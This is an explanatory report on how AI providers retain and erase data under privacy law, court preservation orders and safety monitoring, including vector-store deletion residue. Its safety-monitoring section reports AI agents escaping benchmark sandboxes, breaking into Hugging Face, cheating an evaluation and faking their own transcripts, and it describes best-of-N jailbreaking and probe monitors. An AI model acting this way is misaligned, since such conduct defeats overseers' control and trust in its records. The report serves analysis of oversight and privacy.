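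California's deletion right covers only personal information that a business collected from the consumer, a limit that Article 17 lacks. A company could argue that it produced an embedding or a classifier score rather than collecting it. The consumer could reply that an embedding is her own message in another format, which is the situation AB 1008 addresses. That reply is weaker for a score, which is the company's assessment of the message.

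The Act also has exceptions for security, legal obligations and some internal uses. It excludes medical information covered by health-privacy laws, so the pharmacy's customer might have to rely on those laws instead.

### Logs that the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help the police. A provider develops such a system and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses it in its own work.

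| Article | Who must act | Duty | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | Make it able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | None |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |

The logs must be kept for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. They have to help people find risks, follow how the system performs after its release and monitor its operation. Article 12 lists what a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who checked the result.

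A company could therefore often meet the duty without storing whole conversations. A log for a recruitment tool might record the time, the model version, a code for the application, the score and the person who reviewed it. No general list of required records includes embeddings, activations or reasoning traces, although a provider might need one of them to explain a particular kind of failure.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. On that timetable, no company had to keep these logs in December 2026.

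Most ordinary chatbot conversations would stay outside the rules even then. ChatGPT is not high-risk just because it is a general-purpose chatbot, and a pharmacy chatbot that finds leaflets is not high-risk either. If the pharmacy's chatbot gave advice that made it a medical device, the rules could apply to it from the later date.

The duty to keep logs and the right to erasure are slightly circular, because each has an exception that can depend on the other. Article 17 of the GDPR lets a company refuse erasure if EU law obliges it to keep the data. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require logs to be kept for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

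Suppose a job applicant asks an employer to erase her data one month after its recruitment tool rejected her. The most natural way to reconcile the two laws is to keep the log entry for the remaining five months but erase anything not needed for the log, such as an embedding of her CV. The duty to keep logs doesn't justify keeping the whole file. If the employer expects her to bring a discrimination claim, it might be able to keep more under the exception for legal claims.

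### The order to keep deleted chats

On December 27, 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI, accusing it of copying articles to train its models and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. Other news organisations brought similar cases, and the plaintiffs wanted users' chats as evidence. OpenAI had stored tens of billions of conversations, but it kept deleting those that users had removed, along with temporary chats and old API logs.

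In January 2025, the news organisations asked for an order to stop the deletions. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. When the news organisations renewed their request in May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without an order.

On May 13, 2025, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. If a user deleted a chat the next day, it would disappear from their view, but OpenAI had to keep a copy.

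Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI never stored those API customers' prompts and answers, so it had none to preserve.

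If the pharmacy's customer had asked her question that summer, and the pharmacy used the ordinary API, the order would have kept her question in OpenAI's log past the usual 30 days. Neither she nor the pharmacy could have had it removed.

OpenAI told the court that it was preserving the text of prompts and outputs. The order did not mention embeddings, activations or caches. But whether derived data survived hardly mattered for the chats the order covered, because OpenAI still had their original text.

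### Were the deleted chats different?

The dispute was largely about sampling. No one could read tens of billions of chats, so both sides expected to study a sample. OpenAI argued that the chats it already had were enough. The news organisations replied that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete those chats, which would bias any sample of the remaining ones.

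Suppose, for illustration, that users delete 20% of all chats, and that a newspaper's text appears in 1 of every 10,000 remaining chats and 6 of every 10,000 deleted ones. The rate across all chats is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 per 10,000, so a sample of the remaining chats would show only half the true rate of copying. If the two rates were equal, the deletions would introduce no bias, however many chats users deleted.

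Wang's *Order* of May 16 (2025) left the restriction in place while the parties looked into this. She had earlier given the example of a user who reads Times articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks for all their chats to be deleted. She invited both sides to propose a way to test whether deleted chats differed from the rest.

In its objection of June 3, OpenAI (2025) said there was no evidence that anyone deleted chats for this reason. It calculated from the news organisations' own position that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted kept was unrelated to their claims. It also cited months of engineering work and the harm to users who had trusted it to delete private conversations. It added that the news organisations had known about its deletion practices since early 2024 and had waited months to object.

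OpenAI's strongest point was that API customers could not delete individual entries from the 30-day log, so the theory that guilty users were hiding evidence did not apply to them. Wang nevertheless left the order in place for API data.

On June 26, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want chats deleted because they might be infringing copyright. The court could therefore act on a plausible risk of losing evidence, without proof that it was happening. OpenAI tested the deleted chats, but redactions hide the results in the public version of a later court filing, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

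OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement the court approved on October 9. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to preserve future logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains, wherever the users were.

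Lightcap said the remaining stored data dates from April to September 2025. The data probably begins before the order because chats deleted in April were still in OpenAI's 30-day deletion period in May. The agreement sets no date for erasing the data.

### From keeping chats to handing them over

The duty to preserve a chat is separate from any duty to give it to the other side. The news organisations first asked for a sample of 120 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and later accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a starting point. OpenAI then refused to hand over all 20 million. It said in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99% of them were unrelated to the copyright claims.

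The news organisations, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2025), called the privacy concern a pretext. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the sample, and the company asked her to reconsider. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she found that OpenAI had not shown why users' privacy was at risk once it had de-identified the chats and a protective order restricted their use.

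Stein affirmed Wang's decision on January 5, 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. He considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people in an earlier wiretapping case, because users had voluntarily shared their chats with OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business.

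De-identifying the conversations led to a separate dispute. In a motion for sanctions filed in July 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) said that OpenAI first produced the sample with over 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in late January. A court that relies on redaction to protect users has to leave enough text for the evidence to be useful, and that text may be enough to identify someone.

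The same motion describes a set of 78 million conversations that OpenAI had collected and de-identified by June 2023 to study how often ChatGPT reproduced copyrighted text. If OpenAI unlinked those copies from users' accounts, a user who deleted a chat in 2024 would not have deleted the copy. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs.

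The news organisations also allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the preservation order. They say it replaced more than a million conversations in the sample of 20 million because it had deleted the ones originally chosen, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. OpenAI rejects this account. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), OpenAI says the news organisations want to avoid having to prove their case. No ruling on the sanctions motion appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

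If the allegation is right, some data that users deleted was actually erased, even though a court had said it should be kept. Either way, the case shows how hard it is for an outsider to check what a company has kept or erased.

Courts can also make chats public. In December 2026, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep confidential the records of ChatGPT conversations with the perpetrator of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI had argued that federal communications privacy law protected the accounts. The judge ordered most redactions removed, citing the importance of how ChatGPT had responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health difficulties.

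### How a company can meet both sets of duties

A company needs a legal basis for keeping each kind of data. A legal obligation can justify keeping logs that the AI Act requires, but not data that an American court orders a company to keep, because the GDPR recognises only obligations under the law of the EU or a member state. OpenAI could try to rely on the exception for legal claims, which has no such limit, and on its legitimate interest in defending the lawsuit.

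The EDPB's Opinion sets out a three-step test for legitimate interests. First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Second, the company must have no less intrusive way to pursue it. Third, people's interests and rights must not outweigh it, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. Defending a lawsuit easily passes the first step. Keeping every deleted chat is harder to justify at the second step if a sample would be enough, and at the third because users had been told that deletion was permanent. The same test applies to logs that a provider chooses to keep to detect misuse.

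The order put European businesses that used the API in an even more awkward position. When OpenAI processes data on a customer's behalf, the GDPR requires it to delete or return the data when the service ends, unless EU or member state law requires storage. An American order doesn't fit that exception. The October agreement removed most of the conflict by excluding European requests, but the order had already covered them for more than four months.

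A company that has a reason to keep data must still limit what else it does with them. Lightcap said that OpenAI stored the preserved chats in a separate system, which only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations. This resembles the GDPR's "restriction of processing", under which a company may store disputed data but must stop using them for most other purposes. If OpenAI had left the deleted chats in the search index that ChatGPT uses to find past conversations, it would have reduced users' privacy much more than the lawsuit required.

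In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, lawyers at Duane Morris, advise companies to prepare for such orders. They recommend listing the data that AI systems produce, including embeddings, and building controls that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. A company that can only pause all deletion at once would have to keep everyone's data to preserve a few people's.

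A company that lists embeddings among its records can still leave them out of some legal holds. If it already has to preserve a chat's text, keeping the embedding too will usually add little evidence and give a thief another copy to attack. A classifier score may be more useful to a court, because it can show whether the company had been warned about a dangerous user. The company should decide separately for each kind of record, note the reason, and set a date for checking whether the reason still applies. Once the reason no longer applies, the company has to carry out the erasure it postponed.

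## How much must safety monitoring keep?

Companies often keep data for safety monitoring, and how much they need depends on what the monitor looks for. A monitor that judges one request at a time can score each request and then discard it. Detecting misuse spread over many requests requires keeping some record of earlier ones, though sometimes only a count or a running score. People investigating an incident want the full text, and usually can't say beforehand which parts they will need. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that their most capable models needed monitoring over time but disagreed about who should hold the text.

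### What one request can show

If someone asks a chatbot for help making a nerve agent, a classifier can recognize the problem from that request alone and block it before the model answers, even if the service keeps nothing. Other problems show up only across a series of requests.

| What the monitor looks for | Is one request enough? | History it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A plainly dangerous request | Usually | None |
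| Hundreds of rewordings of a blocked request | No | A count of blocked requests for each account |
| An attack split into harmless-looking steps | No | The content of the steps |
| Stolen credentials | Rarely | The account's usual times, places and volume of use |
| An agent drifting from its task | Sometimes | The user's instructions and the agent's actions so far |

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If a classifier had a 99.5% chance of stopping each variation, the probability that at least one of 500 would get through is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. But a count of blocked requests would expose the attacker early on, and it takes a few bytes and contains none of the user's words.

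Weak signs can also add up. Suppose that 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are twice as likely as other users to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the odds that an account belongs to an attacker to only about 1 in 50,000. Twenty of them, if each were independent evidence, would multiply the original odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, raising them to roughly ten to one. The service would need to store only a running total for each account.

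But the questions wouldn't really be independent. A security consultant might ask all twenty in an afternoon, and the running total would be the same for a criminal, so someone has to look at the questions.

The order and combination of requests can matter too. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. If every request scores close to zero, adding up the scores won't help. A monitor has to compare the content, which means keeping the text or something almost as informative. Storing embeddings instead would protect privacy poorly, since attackers can recover text from them.

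Stolen credentials are different because the thief's requests may be harmless. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse it saw in 2026 involved credentials taken from business customers. A thief could do the same with the API keys that Panfilov and colleagues found in published reasoning traces. If the pharmacy's key is normally used to send a few hundred questions a day from one server and is suddenly used to send 50,000 from another country, the provider can notice the change without reading any of the questions. A thief who imitates the pharmacy's normal traffic would be harder to catch this way.

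OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that continues to act after its user has told it to stop. A provider may be able to catch this without storing the conversation. Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no copy, so the agent's software resends the earlier messages with each request. A live monitor can then compare the instruction to stop with the latest action. This doesn't work if the software has shortened the conversation and dropped the instruction, or if several agents share the work and each request contains only one agent's part.

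### Why investigators want the raw text

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part and that they were looking for a way to get away with cheating on the evaluation.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices together with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts with their raw reasoning traces, many of them millions of tokens long. They had also left 1.2 million file fragments on a message board they had set up without permission. No one could read all this, so METR used AI models to analyse it. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $400,000 in API credits,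 or about $300 per transcript.

The raw text let METR answer questions that probably no one would have thought to ask in advance. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that METR found the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR could not have learned this from a log containing only scores for known kinds of misuse. Summaries of the traces would also have been a weak replacement, since Panfilov and colleagues found many that misrepresented the reasoning.

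METR's discovery also makes the text less trustworthy. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were successfully faked in places, all on a small scale, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts. Companies that keep transcripts as evidence should therefore write them to storage that the agents can't reach. This would stop an agent from editing its record afterwards, but not from writing something misleading to begin with.

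Keeping text doesn't help stop a break-in if nobody reads it in time. Henry quotes OpenAI's statement that its current trace monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor wasn't running at the time. This is the company's own estimate, made after the event. If it is right, checking the traces as the agents wrote them would have been enough to raise the alarm, and the stored transcripts were needed only to work out what had happened.

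The incident only weakly supports keeping customers' conversations. The agents were working for OpenAI, so their transcripts weren't anyone's private chats, although they could contain data taken from Hugging Face. A company can keep complete records of its own experimental agents for years and still delete the pharmacy's conversations after a day.

### Probes that score and discard

A probe needs a model's activations only while it computes a score. The model has already calculated them to produce its answer, so a simple probe adds very little computation. The hardware can then overwrite the activations as usual, and the service can keep or discard the score.

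Anthropic and Google DeepMind published systems of this kind in January 2026. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of that month's papers, describes their shared design as a cascade, in which a probe checks all traffic and a language model examines whatever the probe flags. Anthropic's probes use every layer of the model and score the input and output together, while Google DeepMind's use one middle layer and score only the input.

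Anthropic tested its system on chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological risks, where it held up well against people trying to break it. Google DeepMind worked on cyberattacks, which are harder to tell apart from legitimate security work. Known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried. An attacker who can make hundreds of attempts will often get past such a safeguard, so a developer running a live probe still needs to count attempts.

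Probes can also monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found an internal signal that accompanies cheating on a task and built probes to detect it in real time. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews what they flag and an agent that investigates further. The two January systems cover only misuse by people, not the possibility that a model could learn to evade a probe during reinforcement learning.

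With a cascade, a service can discard most traffic at once and keep only what the probe flags, but it then also discards any attack the probe misses. The service could keep a random sample of the unflagged traffic as well. That can show that a probe has stopped working altogether, but it won't reliably find the few attacks that matter most, because they are rare. If a probe missed 20 harmful requests in every million it let through, a sample of 10,000 would contain 0.2 of them on average, and about four samples in five would contain none.

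### Updating a probe and checking its scores

A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model. When a company trains the model further, the same text can produce different activations, and the probe may become less accurate.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and a probe flags any prompt whose first number is above 0.5. A dangerous prompt produces (0.8, 0.3), so the probe flags it. After a model update, the same prompt produces (0.3, 0.8). The sign of danger has moved to the second number, so the probe scores the prompt at 0.3 and lets it through. No one could tell from the score that the probe had missed a dangerous prompt. A small update might barely change the activations and leave the probe working, so the company has to test the probe after each update.

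To test or retrain a probe, the company needs labelled examples, such as saved text, that it can run through the new model. Saved activations from the old model can't be used this way, because they show only how that model represented the text. Instead of using customers' text, the company can write its own dangerous and harmless prompts and reuse them after every update, though real attacks may look different from the invented ones.

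Saved text can also replace activations when someone wants to check an old score. If the company has kept the old model's weights, it can feed in the recorded prompt, trace and answer and recompute the activations. The model doesn't generate any new text, so the answer can't change. The record must be complete, because the activations will differ if it lacks the pharmacy's hidden instructions or the leaflets the chatbot retrieved.

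Even with a complete record, a recomputed result may not match the original exactly. Computers round each sum, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer kept three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would come to 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would come to 101. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling together.

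The differences are normally tiny, but they can matter near a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.499 might come back as 0.501, and a request that once passed would trigger an alert. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also change which expert the router picks and so have a larger effect on later activations. An auditor who recomputes a score should allow a margin, and the company should record the original score along with the versions of the model and probe that produced it.

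| What the company keeps | Can it check an old score? | Can it train a probe for a new model? | Can it answer a new question about an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | No | No | Rarely |
| Activations | Yes, with the old probe | No | Only what a probe can detect |
| Text | By reading it | Yes | Yes |
| Text and the old model's weights | Yes, within a margin | Yes | Yes, including questions about activations |

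Storing activations for every request is usually not worthwhile. At 16 bits per number, the activations for the pharmacy customer's question would take up about 76,000 times as much space as the question, without protecting her privacy any better. Keeping the weights takes space once per model instead of once per conversation.

There may be exceptions when the model won't be available later. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry says neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations. He argues that reading what a model computes might work even when the model behaves differently under observation. But he also cites Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models and long chains of reasoning. If Henry's argument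 is right, companies have more reason to preserve a model's weights after an incident than to record every activation beforehand.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Zero data retention rules out most of these histories. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering it by default for its most capable models. These were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model but extra safeguards. Anthropic now keeps prompts and answers from these models for 30 days, and will do the same for later models it designates as similarly capable. Consumers and ordinary business customers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their data.

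Anthropic argued that its classifiers can detect some threats only by examining many requests together. Its examples were best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns.

Anthropic stores the data of customers who use its own platform, while Amazon or Google stores the data of those who buy access through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's equivalent. Eligible organisations can add encryption keys that they manage themselves. By default, no one at Anthropic can read the conversations. If an automated system flags one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it. Each time they do, the access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

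Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, refused to run its verified tests because the puzzles would have ended up in Anthropic's records. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't adopt the same rule.

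### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI, by contrast, promised on August 19 to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. It agreed with Anthropic that serious risks may appear only across several interactions, but proposed to look for them without letting its staff see the text.

The system began reaching API customers in phases on September 22, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide to OpenAI's terms. It works like this:

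1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or the system selects one as part of a sample.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner.
3. OpenAI keeps an index entry that points to the record, but no copy of it. If the customer has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't unlock the record.
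4. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert.
5. The customer receives the full alert and investigates. It can choose to show OpenAI the text, for example to appeal against a suspension.

OpenAI staff don't see the text even when the system flags it. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them. The system doesn't apply to ChatGPT's consumer plans, which never had zero data retention.

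"Zero" is therefore misleading for the arrangement as a whole. OpenAI keeps no prompts, but the pharmacy would now have to store and protect up to 30 days of encrypted conversations that it might not have kept otherwise. Convective points out that the customer's own privacy policy has to cover these records.

Under OpenAI's current terms, zero data retention doesn't cover vector stores or the encrypted KV cache. Both can hold enough information to reconstruct a prompt, so a promise to keep no prompts doesn't guarantee that they can't be recovered.

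The terms also allow OpenAI to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after notifying them in writing. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI can impose if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, staff may read content that classifiers flag. Anthropic's June rule made retention the default for a class of models. OpenAI can impose it case by case, so the two policies differ less than OpenAI's announcement suggested.

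In August, OpenAI hadn't explained how its software would read text that its staff couldn't unlock. It promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation now refers customers to that paper for more detail on Private Retention.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its own way of moving the records to the customer, which it had developed with more than 100 business customers. A customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Alerts go to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to review them.

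Customers enable each part separately. A bank could hold the data and the keys and still let Anthropic's staff review alerts, or it could require fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storing and transferring the data. The customer also needs people to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes. A large bank already has a security team for this, but a pharmacy might not.

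The service was still pending in November. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists Claude Fable 5.2 as designated on November 9, describes a phased rollout beginning in the autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications, while everyone else remains under the 30-day rule. Anthropic's live classifiers check all traffic either way, and the company can withdraw the temporary arrangement if a customer misuses it.

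| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, if it chooses |
| Who holds the keys | Eligible customers can add their own | The customer, if it turns on its own keys | The customer, if it chooses |
| What the AI company's staff can see | Flagged text | The category and severity of an alert | Not stated for fully automated review |
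| Who reviews an alert | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer | The customer |
| Not disclosed when announced | Exact criteria for flagging | Exact criteria, and how the software reads encrypted text | Exact criteria, and how the software reads encrypted text |
| Status in November 2026 | In force by default | Phased rollout | Rollout pending, with temporary zero retention for some |

### Who should hold the evidence?

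By September, the two companies had reached similar designs. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research said the August disagreement was about how much raw content a company needs in addition to the alert. Anthropic wanted enough to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the provider to keep the alert. Gogia also pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

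Both companies are probably right that detecting some attacks requires a history. Neither announcement gives figures on how many attacks a stored history has caught that live checks missed, so outsiders can't judge whether 30 days is the right length. A week might catch almost as much, and a patient spy might wait longer than a month. Anthropic's decision to give some customers zero retention for several months suggests that it can tolerate having no history for organisations it has approved and for internal uses, but not necessarily for anyone who opens an account.

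Leaving the evidence with the customer works well when the customer is the victim, such as a bank whose credentials have been stolen, because the victim has every reason to investigate. It works badly when the customer is the attacker, who would receive the alert and control the records. OpenAI's design partly deals with this, because the company also receives the alert's category and severity and can suspend the account. Anthropic's enforcement systems also continue to apply, but Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement what information they would have once the customer holds the text and the alerts.

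An attack spread over several organisations is probably even harder to detect. Suppose a group uses accounts at five companies and requests one part of a hacking tool through each. If each company keeps its records in its own storage under its own keys, the AI company may have only five low-severity alerts to compare. It could design software that reads all five sets of records together, but then each customer would have to trust that its text doesn't reach the others. Central storage makes these attacks easier to detect, but it also gives a thief or a court a single place to find everyone's conversations.

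*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written before OpenAI's rollout, raises the more basic objection that even if employees can't see the data, the company's systems can, because software has to decrypt text to scan it. The article adds that neither company had published an independent audit or addressed whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

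One possible answer is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps a program's memory encrypted so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Before releasing its decryption key, the customer's system gets a signed statement from the processor identifying exactly which program is running, a step called remote attestation. If the customer has approved that version, the program receives the key, scans the text and outputs only an alert. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that such methods can give stronger guarantees than a written policy.

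Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to check that the program does only what the company claims. Each update to a classifier changes the program, so the customer has to approve it again or trust the company to approve it. Tetali lists updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that users also have to trust the hardware manufacturer and the abuse-monitoring system. A monitor can reveal very little about a conversation if it outputs only one of ten categories, but a written explanation could repeat details such as the customer's diagnosis.

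If the pharmacy held its own monitoring records, it could more easily keep the customer's question away from the AI company's staff, but it would have more difficulty erasing the question on request. If she asked for deletion three days after her chat, OpenAI's rules would normally require the pharmacy to keep the encrypted record in its storage for another 27 days. This delay might breach the GDPR's duty to act without undue delay. To delete the record sooner, the pharmacy would need a way to find her conversation among the encrypted files and an agreement with OpenAI allowing it to remove that record.

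## How can a record be erased together with everything derived from it?

To erase a message and everything derived from it, a service has to record the source of each derived item, or encrypt the items so that destroying a key makes them all unreadable. Both methods have worked in experiments, but a service has to set them up before it stores the first message. Otherwise, deleting a message often leaves its embedding behind, because the two are in different databases and many search indexes hide deleted entries instead of removing them.

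### Why the embedding outlives the text

Because the pharmacy's chat history and vector store are separate, deleting a message removes its embedding only if the developers wrote code to connect the two. Large services are divided in the same way. ChatGPT, for example, deletes saved memories separately from chats, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with long-term memory.

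The order of deletion can matter too. In Azure AI Search, a program called an indexer copies documents into a search index and can later remove the entries for deleted ones. For some data sources, Microsoft tells developers to mark a document as deleted, run the indexer, and only then remove the document. If they remove it first, its entries stay in the index. In *Document not deleted when Blob is removed using Indexers*, Greentree describes a setup with two indexes in a row, where the pieces of a deleted file disappeared from the first index but not from the second. Azure also returns the same success code whether or not the requested entry exists, so a failed deletion can look like a success.

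Even a deletion request that reaches the right entry may only hide it. Many vector stores use an index called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a graph in which each embedding has links to a few dozen similar ones. A search starts at one embedding, moves to the linked embedding closest to the query, and continues until no link leads any closer. Upper layers with fewer embeddings let it cover long distances in a few steps. The search is fast because it examines only a small part of the index, but it relies on each embedding as part of the route to others. If the lithium question is the only link between messages about painkillers and messages about bipolar disorder, removing it could make some of those messages impossible to find.

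*How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui, 2025) compares three ways to delete an entry. Logical deletion flags the entry so that searches omit it. Physical deletion removes the entry and its links. Rebuilding makes a new graph from the remaining entries. Logical deletion was the fastest, but search became less accurate with repeated updates. Rebuilding gave the best search results but was slow when deletions came in small batches, as erasure requests usually do. For services that need very accurate search, the researchers suggest flagging entries until accuracy is about to fall below a target, then rebuilding. A deleted message could therefore stay in the index until the next rebuild.

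In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tested what someone could recover after a logical deletion. They stored embeddings of 5,000 Wikipedia articles in ChromaDB, an open-source vector store, and deleted 500 of them through its normal interface. ChromaDB no longer returned those 500, but the researchers could still read all of them, almost unchanged, from the index file. Text reconstructed from them with the released vec2text model had a Rouge-L of 21 out of 100, compared with about 7 for embeddings that noise had made useless. From the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies, they recovered 26% of people's names and 46% of places. The Wikipedia texts were up to 512 characters long, far longer than those vec2text handles best, so short chat messages would probably be easier to recover.

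Qdrant, another vector store, also marks deleted entries first and removes them later. According to Qdrant's *Optimizer*, by default it cleans up a segment of the index only when the segment has at least 1,000 entries and more than 20% of them are marked. In a segment of 10,000 messages, the pharmacy would have to delete over 2,000 to trigger a clean-up. The pharmacy can lower the threshold, but under the default settings a customer's twelve deleted messages could stay on disk until some other change caused Qdrant to rebuild the segment.

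Weaviate cleans up more often, every five minutes by default, according to Weaviate's *Vector index*. Chakraborttii and colleagues list it among the stores that keep deleted embeddings because its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after a deletion, but they couldn't read the embeddings from those files. A reply in the forum thread *Storage Size Not Reducing After Deleting Content Chunks in Weaviate* explains that deletions add markers, and that Weaviate frees the space only after compacting its files several times. So some growth is normal and doesn't show how long the embeddings last.

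Actian says users of its vector database can recover deleted entries until they compact the collection.

Cleaning up the live index doesn't change its backups, and Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered just as much from a copy made before a rebuild. Many ordinary databases also mark a deleted row's space as free without overwriting it. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports that when version 2.2.1 of mem0, an open-source program that gives AI agents long-term memory, deleted a memory, it wrote the old text into a history table.

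### Linking each record to its source

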